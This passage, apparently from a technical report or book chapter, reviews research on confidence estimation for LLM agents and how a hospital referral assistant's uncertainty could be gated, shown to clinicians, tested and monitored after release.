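Forecasts during a run are meant to let the system stop a run that is likely to fail and save the remaining steps. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested this with web-research agents that could make up to 80 tool calls. They used five open-weight models (two versions of Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6) and three benchmarks: BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, its Chinese counterpart, and the text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Halfway through, mean confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. The paper doesn't break these averages down by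 model or benchmark.

The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the main prompt asked how likely the next step was to turn up useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. An agent can correctly expect to find a useful page and still give a wrong answer. The evidence on ranking is stronger. Halfway through, none of the signals tested, including token probabilities, had an average AUROC above 0.60. All were below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, and the AUROC for stated confidence jumped to 0.85 at the end. On one model, two other prompts that asked about the final answer gave the same pattern.

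Li and colleagues argue that this happens because agents keep changing direction. On BrowseComp, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs, and the average was 8.5 per run. Low confidence at step 15 may only mean that the current search is going badly, and the agent may drop it at step 16. Confidence had almost no correlation with the run's outcome until the last change of direction, but the correlation was moderate within five steps after it. This pattern held for both easy and hard questions in the one model and benchmark where they checked, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

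Confidence at the halfway point was a poor basis for stopping runs early. A rule that stopped every run with confidence below 0.9 at that point would catch 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the runs it stopped would have failed, barely more than the 62% expected from picking runs at random. The same cut-off at the end of the run caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged were wrong. Li and colleagues also found that letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence was low gave more right answers, for a similar number of steps, than making it pause and rethink whenever confidence dropped.

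This doesn't apply to every kind of agent. On TerminalBench, where agents run commands that create and change files, halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Those agents changed direction much less often, perhaps because their earlier actions constrained them. An outside observer can also help. On BrowseComp, a second model that watched GLM-4.7 for repeated failed searches had a halfway AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence.

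A referral agent that only reads guidelines and results resembles the web researchers, so the hospital should let it finish before judging it. Once the agent can write to patients or change bookings, restarting it is no longer harmless, because a second run may send a duplicate letter.

### Better scores for a whole run

Four recent proposals try to improve on the agent's stated confidence, and they are useful at different points in a run.

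Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates early in a run. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each task several times and rewarded its confidence at every step by how close it was to the final outcome, using the squared error that Damani and colleagues used for single answers. In live ALFWorld runs, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of that came from learning that success was rare, since mean confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Confidence also became better at ranking successful runs above failed ones, but this improvement was smaller, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

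Hathidara then separated two skills that this AUROC mixes. From its first step, the agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Another environment, TextWorld, showed some improvement in the second skill, but only in the first few steps. A score like this can help a hospital decide which letters to give the agent, but not when to interrupt it. The step count still ranked at least as well over the full length of a run, although it is useless in the first few steps, when it is nearly the same for every run.

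A Bayesian network can carry uncertainty from one stage of a run to the next. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026) scored uncertainty at three stages of a document-retrieval system: planning the search, evaluating the evidence and writing the answer. The network treats the run as failed if any stage fails. On 200 HotpotQA questions, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.72 for both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-Nano, slightly above the best single stage. Its calibration error was 0.14 for the first model and 0.11 for the second, compared with 0.25 and 0.27 for the answer stage alone.

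On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the combined score did worse than the answer stage's score alone and had a calibration error of almost 0.5. The planning score was no better than chance, but the network let a low planning score pull down the combined score however high the other scores were. Under this rule, three independent stages that are each 80% likely to be sound give a combined score of 0.8³ = 51%, which is the multiplication problem again. The test used two old models and too few questions for firm conclusions, but it suggests leaving out any stage whose score is no better than chance on its own.

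After the run, a calibrator can use the whole trajectory. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculated 48 features from the agent's token probabilities, such as how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, and its values at the start and end. A logistic regression turned the features into one probability. These are the results for the better of its two versions:

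| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, calibrator | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The method improves calibration much more than ranking, and simpler methods can achieve part of the calibration gain. On GPQA, applying one temperature to the token probabilities of the last step gave an ECE of 0.139. The calibrator's performance also depends on the tasks used to train it. One trained on SimpleQA worked slightly better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA, but one trained on multiple-choice exam questions had an ECE of 0.504 on Humanity's Last Exam. A version trained on seven benchmarks had the best calibration on an eighth, GAIA, which tests general assistants, but it ranked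 runs less well than a calibrator trained on GAIA. The method can't be used with commercial models that hide their token probabilities.

### Handing over during the run

The fourth proposal is about acting on a score. In Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a cheap model updates its estimated chance of success as it works and hands the task to a stronger one when that chance falls too low. Let q be the probability that the stronger system succeeds, γ the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong result, κ the cost of each further step and n the number of steps left. Handing over now is cheaper than finishing the run when the estimate is below

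q − γ/L + nκ/L.

If the stronger system is a clinician who is right 95% of the time, and the penalty is still 4 units for a review and 25 for an error, the threshold with no steps left is 0.95 − 4/25 = 0.79, the same cut-off the hospital derived earlier for imperfect reviewers. With 20 steps left, at an invented 0.05 units each, the threshold rises to 0.83.

This formula ignores the chance that the next step will make things clearer, so it escalates tasks too soon. In a simulation with 40 steps, it escalated 68% of tasks, most at the first step, and 93.4% of results were right. A version that accounted for the value of waiting escalated 40%, cost less and got 96.0% right.

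The simulation assumes that useful evidence arrives from the start and keeps accumulating, but Li and colleagues did not find this pattern in web research. When 30% of failing runs in Shaikh's simulation were made to look like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the system asked for help less often, and no choice of threshold can fix this problem. In a first trial with real models, a small coding model could hand over to a larger one partway through writing a program. This beat the usual practice of checking after the answer is complete, at equal cost, but writing one program is quite different from a 50-step run.

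### Using a failure predictor on a new agent

A hospital could also train a separate program to monitor its agent and predict how each run will end. If the hospital later changes the agent's model, it will want to know whether the predictor still works. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* tested this on 4,989 runs in which ten models tried to fix software bugs. The predictor was trained on runs from some of the models, then tested on runs from a model left out of training. It predicted success or failure once its confidence in either outcome reached 95%.

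The predictor mostly transferred well to unfamiliar agents. Between two such agents, the same predictor's calibration typically differed by about 2 points for success and 4 for failure. But it was about 14 points too confident when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini, and 11 points too confident when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. Both errors persisted when the researcher changed the training models, the tasks and the thresholds. An attempt to reproduce them on TerminalBench was inconclusive, partly because the predictor's confidence was never high enough there to predict success. Good average transfer therefore doesn't show that the predictor will be reliable for a particular new agent, and the hospital should test it on that agent's completed runs before letting it stop live ones.

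### Where to put the checkpoints

In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the first wrong step came early, about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5 and a fifth of the way for Llama. Average confidence in the action at that step was 0.86 and 0.84, so a gate with the hospital's cut-off would have let many of these errors through. In about 60% of these runs, the agents got back to being as close to the goal as they were before the error, but no more than 10% of the runs succeeded, because the agents had used up their steps undoing the damage. An early checkpoint should therefore rely on outside evidence, such as the patient number and the guideline's version, instead of asking the agent to rate its own progress.

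The risk of failure alone isn't enough to decide where to step in. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing the expected result of intervening now with that of carrying on. An agent may be as likely to open the wrong file as to email the wrong person, but only the first mistake is easy to reverse. In the referral example, a poor guideline search might cost 0.1 units to repeat, so a review costing 4 units is never worthwhile. If the agent wrongly cancels a patient's existing appointment and someone else takes the slot, the cost might be 100 units. By the simple cost rule, the agent could cancel without review only if its confidence were above 1 − 4/100 = 0.96. No agent here has shown that it can state 0.96 reliably mid-run, so a person should approve every such cancellation.

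A reasonable set of checkpoints for the referral agent would be these.

| Checkpoint | What to test | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | The agent's record on this type of letter | Give the letter to a clinician |
| After the first search and lookup | Guideline version, patient number and dates | Fetch again, then stop |
| When the run outlasts nearly all successful ones | Number of steps taken | Hand over, with a list of what the agent has done |
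| Before any irreversible action | The details of the action, and a person's approval | Withhold the action |
| At the end | Final confidence, corrected on past runs | Restart once, then send to review |

The hospital can make the fourth checkpoint less burdensome by having the agent save letters and bookings as drafts, then send the letters and make the bookings at the end. One approval then covers the whole run. Until that approval, the hospital can discard the run and start again without patients noticing.

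## Showing uncertainty to the person who decides

When the gate sends a letter for review, a clinician must decide what to do with it. The wording on the screen can mislead them even if every score behind it is sound. Researchers have tested several ways of showing uncertainty and found mixed results, but almost none of the participants were clinicians.

### One referral in seven forms

For the letter about the tired 58-year-old who has lost weight over six weeks, the assistant might propose "routine" with a corrected confidence of 0.69, partly because it assumes that the weight loss was intentional. The screen could show this uncertainty in any of the following ways. The figures for similar letters are invented.

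| Form | What the clinician reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Routine. 69% likely to be right." | Gives no reason for the doubt |
| Verbal grade | "Routine. Probably right." | People disagree about what "probably" means |
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but this referral looks routine." | Could mean almost any level of doubt |
| Highlighted claim | "Routine. The March blood count was normal and the **weight loss was intentional**." | Makes the other claims look safe |
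| Set of answers | "Urgent or routine." | Doesn't rank the answers |
| Record on similar cases | "Routine. The assistant was right on 26 of 40 earlier letters about weight loss in patients over 50." | Rough when the group is small |
| Item to check | "Routine if the weight loss was intentional. The letter doesn't say. Ask the patient." | Covers only doubts that the pipeline has detected |

The result of 26 out of 40 is imprecise, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. Highlighting also comes in many styles. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, by Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues, proposes and evaluates eight visual conventions for marking doubt in summaries.

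Only the form that names an item to check shows the clinician what to do next. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) reviews earlier research and concludes that people benefit most when a system explains why it is unsure. It also cites a study in which intelligence analysts responded slightly more to verbal grades than to visual displays, but were inconsistent with both. The review supports naming the item, but none of the experiments below tested that form directly.

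### First-person hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI but could search the web. The others also saw answers from a supposed AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and half of them were right. For two of the groups that saw AI answers, half the answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

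| Group | People | Same answer as the AI | Right answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |
| AI, no hedges | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nine points, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. But people with no AI still did best, and they were faster. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers without hedges were right 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people with no AI. When the AI was right, people who saw its answers without hedges were right 89% of the time, compared with 78% for people with no AI. An AI that was right more than half the time would therefore have looked better in this comparison.

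People don't seem to have used the hedges to judge particular answers. In the first-person group, they were right on 75.7% of questions with a hedge and 73.6% of those without one. Most of the gain over the group that saw no hedges therefore appeared even on questions without a hedge, which suggests that people had become warier of the whole system. That was sensible, since the hedges were random. A hospital wants clinicians to be wary of specific marks, because general wariness will also make them reject good ones.

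### More detail can reduce checking

Showing uncertainty in finer detail might help people see which part of a long answer is doubtful, which a single score hides. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested different levels of detail on 192 people who didn't work in medicine, divided equally among four groups. Everyone saw the same eight answers to medical questions, half of them wrong, written by GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. One group saw no display of uncertainty, the second saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and the fourth saw red shading on individual words. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

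| Display | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |

Shading the words raised the odds of agreeing with the AI by 62%, and agreement went up for wrong answers as well as right ones. People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked outside sources much less, and one explained, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". The diagram and the whole-answer score both lowered people's confidence in their own answers, to 3.96 and 4.09 respectively on a five-point scale, compared with 4.25 for people who saw no uncertainty.

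No display improved accuracy or changed the time people took, although groups of 48 could easily have missed a modest benefit. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores were token probabilities, while the other two displays used the model's stated confidence, and each had its own graphics. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept scores that were too confident about wrong answers, because real systems produce them. The results are therefore a warning about the displays that developers can easily build today, and better scores might help. For the referral assistant, the obvious precaution is to put the relevant sentence of the letter next to any highlighted claim, so that the reader can check the claim without searching the letter.

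### Overall accuracy, confidence and similar cases

An accuracy figure for the whole system is easier to supply than a score for each case, but it seems to help much less. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 members of the public judged from a short table of facts whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups had help from a random forest, a conventional statistical model that was right on 80% of cases. After 10 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more for a bonus and learned the right answer after each one.

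| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No helper | 78.0% |
| The helper's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer, and a statement that the helper is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no helper, and they also scored slightly higher than the helper alone. The researchers found "similar people" by training a decision tree to predict the helper's mistakes. The tree sorted cases into groups, and the screen showed how often the helper had been right in the current case's group.

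*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) retells this study for physicians. Its abstract says that stating the AI's overall accuracy didn't improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar cases did. Both statements fit the original results, but the abstract leaves out that showing plain confidence did at least as well. It also says that performance on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong, a claim the original figures give little support.

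Behzad and colleagues made both displays misleadingly high on half of the helper's errors. In those cases, showing the record multiplied the odds that people would follow the wrong answer by 1.9, compared with showing the answer alone. Showing confidence multiplied them by 2.8, but the difference between the two displays wasn't statistically significant. When the displays gave a low figure for a wrong answer, showing confidence cut the odds of following it by 39%, and showing the record cut them by 45%.

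A display that people take seriously will therefore do harm whenever its number is badly wrong. The study also included no physicians, and participants got immediate feedback on every case, which a clinician reading referrals almost never gets. A hospital could reasonably show either figure. The record may be easier to explain, but it needs enough similar letters.

### People stop saying "I don't know"

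All of these displays rely on people acting on the doubt they see, sometimes by declining to decide. Advice may make them less likely to decline. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated one, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model chosen partly because it almost always got these questions wrong.

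In the last three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. These are the shares of questions on which people declined to answer:

| Experiment | How advice appeared | No money: without → with AI | Money: without → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | 36% → 6% | – |
| 1b | Stored answers, on request | 44% → 3% | – |
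| 2 | Stored answers, on request | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | Same, with payment reminders | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

When people were not paid for accuracy, those with AI correctly answered 9.2% of questions, compared with 27.5% for those without it. Yet in the second experiment, which measured confidence, those with AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

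Payment changed how people used the advice more than it changed their willingness to decline. They asked for it a little less often, on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3 in the third experiment. Right answers among people with AI rose from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14% in the three paid experiments. They also declined more often in the last two, but still far less than people without AI. Based on the third experiment's averages, someone with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, and someone without it would lose about 3 cents.

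Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately used wrong advice because answering more often when the advice is good may simply be sensible, and they wanted to rule out that explanation. But this means we can't infer much about ordinary assistants from the fall in accuracy. Three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often got all but the hardest question right, and when advice is usually right, replacing "I don't know" with it will usually improve the answer. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the advice is usually right. They also note that the study used only one type of question and small stakes.

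The advice also came without a confidence score or any other display of uncertainty, so we can't tell from the experiments whether one would have helped. Still, the effect was large and appeared in all five experiments. A hospital should give its reviewers a "can't decide from this letter" button that is as easy to use as the other two, and check whether reviewers use it less once the assistant's mark appears on the screen.

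### Whether prediction sets help people decide

The best evidence for showing a set of possible answers is a preregistered randomized trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. People had to name an object that flashed on screen for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classify a name in a sentence. They got either no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set, which grows when the model is less certain. The two kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often. Each combination of task and help had 50 participants.

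Conformal sets substantially improved accuracy on all three tasks. Cohen's d (the difference between group averages divided by the typical spread between people) was 0.8 to 1.0 compared with no help and 0.4 to 0.7 compared with three fixed answers. People also chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as its stated coverage warranted. But they weren't consistently faster, and on two of the three tasks the model's top answer was right more often than the people using the sets. On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59% of the time and the model 67%.

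In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) doubt that sets are a good aid in general. A set doesn't show which of its members is more likely, so the person has to invent a rule for choosing among them. A calibrated probability can be combined directly with how harmful each error would be. People also easily misread the coverage rate, which is an average over many cases, as the chance that the set in front of them is right. That mistake could be serious for the referral assistant. In the earlier example with 90% coverage, 15.4% of the single marks were wrong, so "routine" with a 90% label would overstate the evidence.

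They also point out that the person may have information the model lacks. A clinician may have met the patient, or know that the referring doctor rarely refers anyone. This problem affects probabilities as well as sets, because a score calibrated on the referral letter alone can be wrong once the clinician adds what they know.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the model's ranking and probabilities, so they showed only that a set is better than nothing or a fixed list. They didn't compare it with a single answer and a good confidence score, which Hullman and colleagues prefer on theoretical grounds. For the assistant's two marks, the number is the better choice. In the earlier example of twelve clinics, a short set with a probability beside each clinic would keep the benefits of both and be worth testing against a single answer.

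### Testing the clinician and the assistant together

A sensible display to try first for the referral assistant is the proposed mark, the item to check and the corrected probability. Whether it helps is an empirical question, and the hospital can answer it by comparing three conditions, much as Kim and colleagues did:

1. The clinician sees the letter, the guideline and the blood results.
2. The clinician also sees the assistant's mark and reasons.
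3. The clinician also sees the uncertainty display.

The letters should be ones the gate would send to review. With corrected scores, the gate sends 600 of the 1,000 test letters to review, and the assistant's mark is right for 392 of them. A random 300 of these would contain about 196 right marks and 104 wrong ones. The sample should keep that proportion. Adding more wrong marks would give results faster, but clinicians who notice many errors will become warier than they would be in normal work. Each clinician should see a letter only once, and each letter should appear in all three conditions with different clinicians.

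Suppose the results per 300 letters were these (again invented):

| Result | Alone | With advice | With advice and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, of 196 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 104 | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| Wrong final marks | 15 (5.0%) | 24 (8.0%) | 17 (5.7%) |
| Time per letter | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

In the first column, "rejected" and "accepted" mean that the clinician disagreed or agreed with a mark they never saw. The test needs this column because clinicians make some of the same mistakes as the assistant even without seeing its marks. Of the 20 wrong marks accepted in the second column, perhaps only 14 are due to the advice.

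Time savings also affect the comparison in the table. If the 4-unit cost of a review covers ten minutes of a clinician's time, each minute costs 0.4 units. Advice alone then saves 240 units of time but adds nine errors, which cost 225, so the hospital gains only 15 units. Advice with uncertainty saves 180 units and adds two errors, which cost 50, for a gain of 130. The separate limit on urgent patients marked "routine" still applies.

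A single set of 300 letters is too small to establish any of this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 8%, the test needs about 1,050 readings in each condition, and more if some clinicians or letters produce many of the errors. Twelve clinicians who each read all 300 letters would provide 1,200 readings per condition, and each clinician would need about 44 hours. A hospital that can't spare the time can run a smaller test, but it will detect only larger effects.

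It should also group the wrong advice by confidence level, as Behzad and colleagues did. About 30 of the 104 wrong marks would come from the band that originally scored 0.85, where the display gives the most misleading reassurance. If clinicians accept most of those but catch the wrong marks at other confidence levels, they are reading the display correctly and the scores need improving. If they accept wrong marks at every confidence level, the display needs improving instead.

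Hullman and colleagues suggest another way to separate the two. They calculate the average loss for an ideal decision-maker who doesn't see the signal, then subtract the loss for one who does. For the choice between accepting a mark and reviewing it, the best policy without scores is to review everything, which gives a loss of 4,000 units per 1,000 letters. With corrected scores, the best policy reduces the loss to 3,400. The scores are therefore worth at most 600 units to someone who has no other information, however the screen displays them. If staff who see only the scores reduce the loss to 3,700, they gain half the possible benefit.

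Results should also be reported separately for junior doctors, senior doctors and specialists working outside their own field. A senior clinician may see at once that the letter never called the weight loss intentional, while a junior one may accept the assistant's claim that it did. The experiments above give little guidance on these differences because they mostly recruited members of the public online. Dreslin and Baweja cite one finding that certifying an AI system raised novices' trust but could lower experts' trust, so the same display may well raise trust in one group and lower it in the other.

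### Why stated trust is a poor outcome measure

Asking clinicians whether they trust the assistant would be much cheaper, but their answers may not reflect the quality of their decisions. In the study of hedges, the first-person version raised accuracy by nine points, while ratings of the AI's trustworthiness stayed almost the same, at 3.86 out of 5 compared with 3.90. Willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91. A company that chose its wording by willingness to use would have preferred the impersonal hedge, which scored 3.36 but had no clear benefit.

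People also overestimate how well they understand a system. The group that saw no hedges rated its understanding of the AI's answers, including when they might be wrong, at 4.04 out of 5, but got only a third of the questions right when the AI was wrong. In the income study, the groups gave similar ratings for trust and understanding even though their scores differed.

People's reports of even simple actions can be unreliable. Kim and colleagues found that participants said they had used the linked pages for 64–72% of answers but had opened a link for only 31–35%. Some had apparently read only the titles. The hospital's software should therefore record whether a clinician opened the guideline, and the test should use that record.

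Interviews are still useful for finding out why a display fails. When participants in the hedge study were asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, most said it couldn't answer the question properly, but a few thought it was avoiding liability. A clinician who reads "69%" as a legal disclaimer will ignore it, however well calibrated it is.

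## Keeping the uncertainty valid in use

A test result applies to one version of the assistant, one stream of letters and one set of working habits. Any of these can change in the week after release, and the assistant's confidence scores will look the same as before.

### What goes out of date

A new model version can shift scores substantially. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and counted how often each model gave a rating on the "accept" side of a four-point scale. The main sample had 24 papers, a few of which Guo excluded for some models.

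| What changed | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 replaced by Opus 5.5 | 82% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced by Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 79% | 8% |
| Shorter system prompt, Opus 4.6 | 82% | 57% |
| Shorter system prompt, Opus 5.5 | 12% | 12% |

On larger random samples, the two version changes lowered acceptance by 52 and 53 percentage points. The ranking of papers changed much less. On 57 further papers, the two Opus versions' rankings correlated at 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. A threshold set for the old version would therefore have led the new version to accept a very different share of papers. Even when told that about 30% of papers are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%.

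These scores are ratings of papers, not stated confidence, and Guo won't compare them with the conference's decisions until 16 December 2026, so nobody knows yet which version is more accurate. OpenAI's models also varied much less, accepting between 0% and 29% in every generation. But *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found similar shifts in essay marking, where severity changed in all five pairs of model versions it compared. A measure of agreement rose with one Claude Sonnet update and fell with the next.

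A better average can also hide new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that updates can raise accuracy while breaking cases that the old version got right, and that no single signal reliably predicts which ones. Suppose a new version corrects 88 of the assistant's 248 wrong marks but gets 40 previously right ones wrong, most of them for urgent patients. Accuracy still rises from 75.2% to 80%. The hospital should run both versions on the same letters and read every mark that got worse.

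The evidence is mixed on how much changing a prompt affects confidence scores. Zong and colleagues reworded a prompt for GPT-4o mini in four ways and saw little change in calibration error. *Look It Up* (2025) tried two wordings of the confidence request on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the scores from the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Scores that correlate this well can still fall on different sides of the cut-off, and larger edits are riskier. In Guo's study, deleting one sentence that told models not to inflate scores raised acceptance by 8 to 21 points.

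New documents can change which answer is correct. If a revised guideline makes unexplained weight loss urgent in everyone over 50, some of the hospital's old "routine" labels become wrong, and a test that reuses them will mark the assistant wrong for following the new guideline. There seem to be few before-and-after measurements of this effect.

The best evidence on changes in patients and working practices comes from conventional clinical software. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four prediction systems in one healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

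| System | Slope: before release → first 6 months → later | AUROC over the same periods |
|---|---|---|
| A: patient deterioration | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 |
| B: sepsis | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 |
| C: diagnosis | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 |
| D: outcomes after imaging | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 |

Monitoring only AUROC would have revealed little wrong with A or B for six months. A slope of 0.71 needs about the same correction as a temperature of 1.4. System D lost more of its ranking ability, so calibration isn't always what deteriorates most. Loss of calibration was much more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with patients' demographics. These associations come from a single organization, but they suggest an easy-to-measure warning sign, because a hospital can count missing blood results the same day, without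 waiting for a diagnosis.

Using a model on different patients can do similar damage. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid-cancer model that kept an AUROC near 0.90 on patients from elsewhere. However, its calibration slope on those patients was 0.304, and the number of events was only 61% of what it predicted.

Reviewers' habits are the least studied of these causes. Kopanitsa had data on how staff acknowledged or overrode alerts for two systems and found no clear link with calibration. But a change in habits can still make the threshold wrong, even when the assistant's scores are as accurate as before. Under the earlier cost rule, if reviewers' error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the best threshold falls from 0.79 to 0.74.

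### A monitoring plan

The hospital needs some signals that arrive quickly and others that measure errors directly. The limits below are invented, apart from those that follow from the test results.

| What to track | How often | Alarm | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit of accepted marks | 200 a month | 28 wrong | Audit 200 more |
| 100 fixed letters, run again | Weekly | More changed decisions than between two runs at release | Stop accepting marks and look for a new version |
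| Share of letters in each confidence band | Weekly | A shift too large for chance | Bring the audit forward |
| Escalation rate | Every 500 letters | Fewer than 267 or more than 333 | Check for new templates, clinics or faults |
| Missing or late blood results | Daily | Twice the rate at release | Repair the lookup |
| Reviewers' marks on letters with known answers | Quarterly | More than 5% wrong | Retrain reviewers or reset the cut-off |
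| Later diagnoses and emergency admissions | 30 and 90 days after each letter | Any serious case marked "routine" | Investigate the case |

The fixed letters are included because providers update models under unchanged names, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out. According to the same paper, anyone who reports "no change" should state how large a change they could have missed. If none of the 100 decisions changes, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of decisions on such letters have changed.

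The escalation limits are based on a gate that uses only corrected confidence. In testing, this gate sent 60% of letters to review, or 300 in every 500. A count would fall outside the limits by chance in fewer than 0.3% of batches. Neither the escalation rate nor the spread of confidence can show whether accuracy has changed. Clearer letters could raise both confidence and accuracy, but accuracy could also fall without any change in confidence if a guideline were withdrawn.

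Outcomes arrive late, and in Kopanitsa's study the delay was one to three days for transfers to intensive care and two to eight weeks for confirmed diagnoses. The hospital should compare groups of letters at the same age, because last week's letters will always appear to have had fewer bad outcomes than last year's. A bad outcome is a reason to review the case, but it doesn't by itself mean the mark was wrong.

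The audit alone can't cover rare errors. At 200 letters a month, it would take about two and a half years to collect the 300 urgent letters that the 1% limit requires. The hospital therefore has to audit extra letters about urgent patients, whom it can find through later diagnoses.

The fallback is for clinicians to mark every letter, as they did before. Review work would rise by two-thirds, from 600 letters per 1,000 to all 1,000, so the hospital needs to arrange the staff before release. The screen should stop showing confidence scores during the fallback, because they may no longer be right. Clinicians should also recheck marks accepted since the last satisfactory audit, starting with "routine" ones. The hospital could instead return to the previous model, but only if the provider still offers it and the letters haven't changed.

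### Why escalated cases give a biased picture

Clinicians already read every escalated letter, which provides labels without extra work, but those labels don't measure the error rate among accepted marks, because the gate escalates letters that look doubtful. In the test, 208 of the 600 escalated marks (35%) were wrong, compared with 10% of the accepted ones. If the error rate among accepted marks later doubled to 20%, the rate among escalated marks could stay at 35%, and checking only the escalated letters would miss the increase.

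Comparing letters with equal confidence doesn't remove the bias. In the earlier example, the pipeline's checks stopped 42 letters from the top band, and 18 of those had the right mark. An engineer who refitted the correction on those 42 letters would lower the band's score from 0.90 to 0.43, although 95.5% of the accepted marks in the band were right.

A random audit fixes this if the engineer weights the results properly. Suppose the hospital audits half of the 400 accepted letters and finds 20 errors. Each audited letter represents two accepted letters, so the estimated total is 208 + 2 × 20 = 248 errors in 1,000, which matches the full test.

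As in the release test, the auditors must not see the assistant's mark. Reviewers who see it will accept some of its errors, so labels from ordinary reviews would count those errors as correct.

### Working through one audit

Suppose the hospital had accepted a 10% error rate at release instead of insisting on 5%. An audit of 200 accepted marks should then find about 20 errors, but chance alone will often produce 23 or 24. The probability of finding k or more when the true rate is 10% is

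P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(200, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(200−j), summed from j = k to 200,

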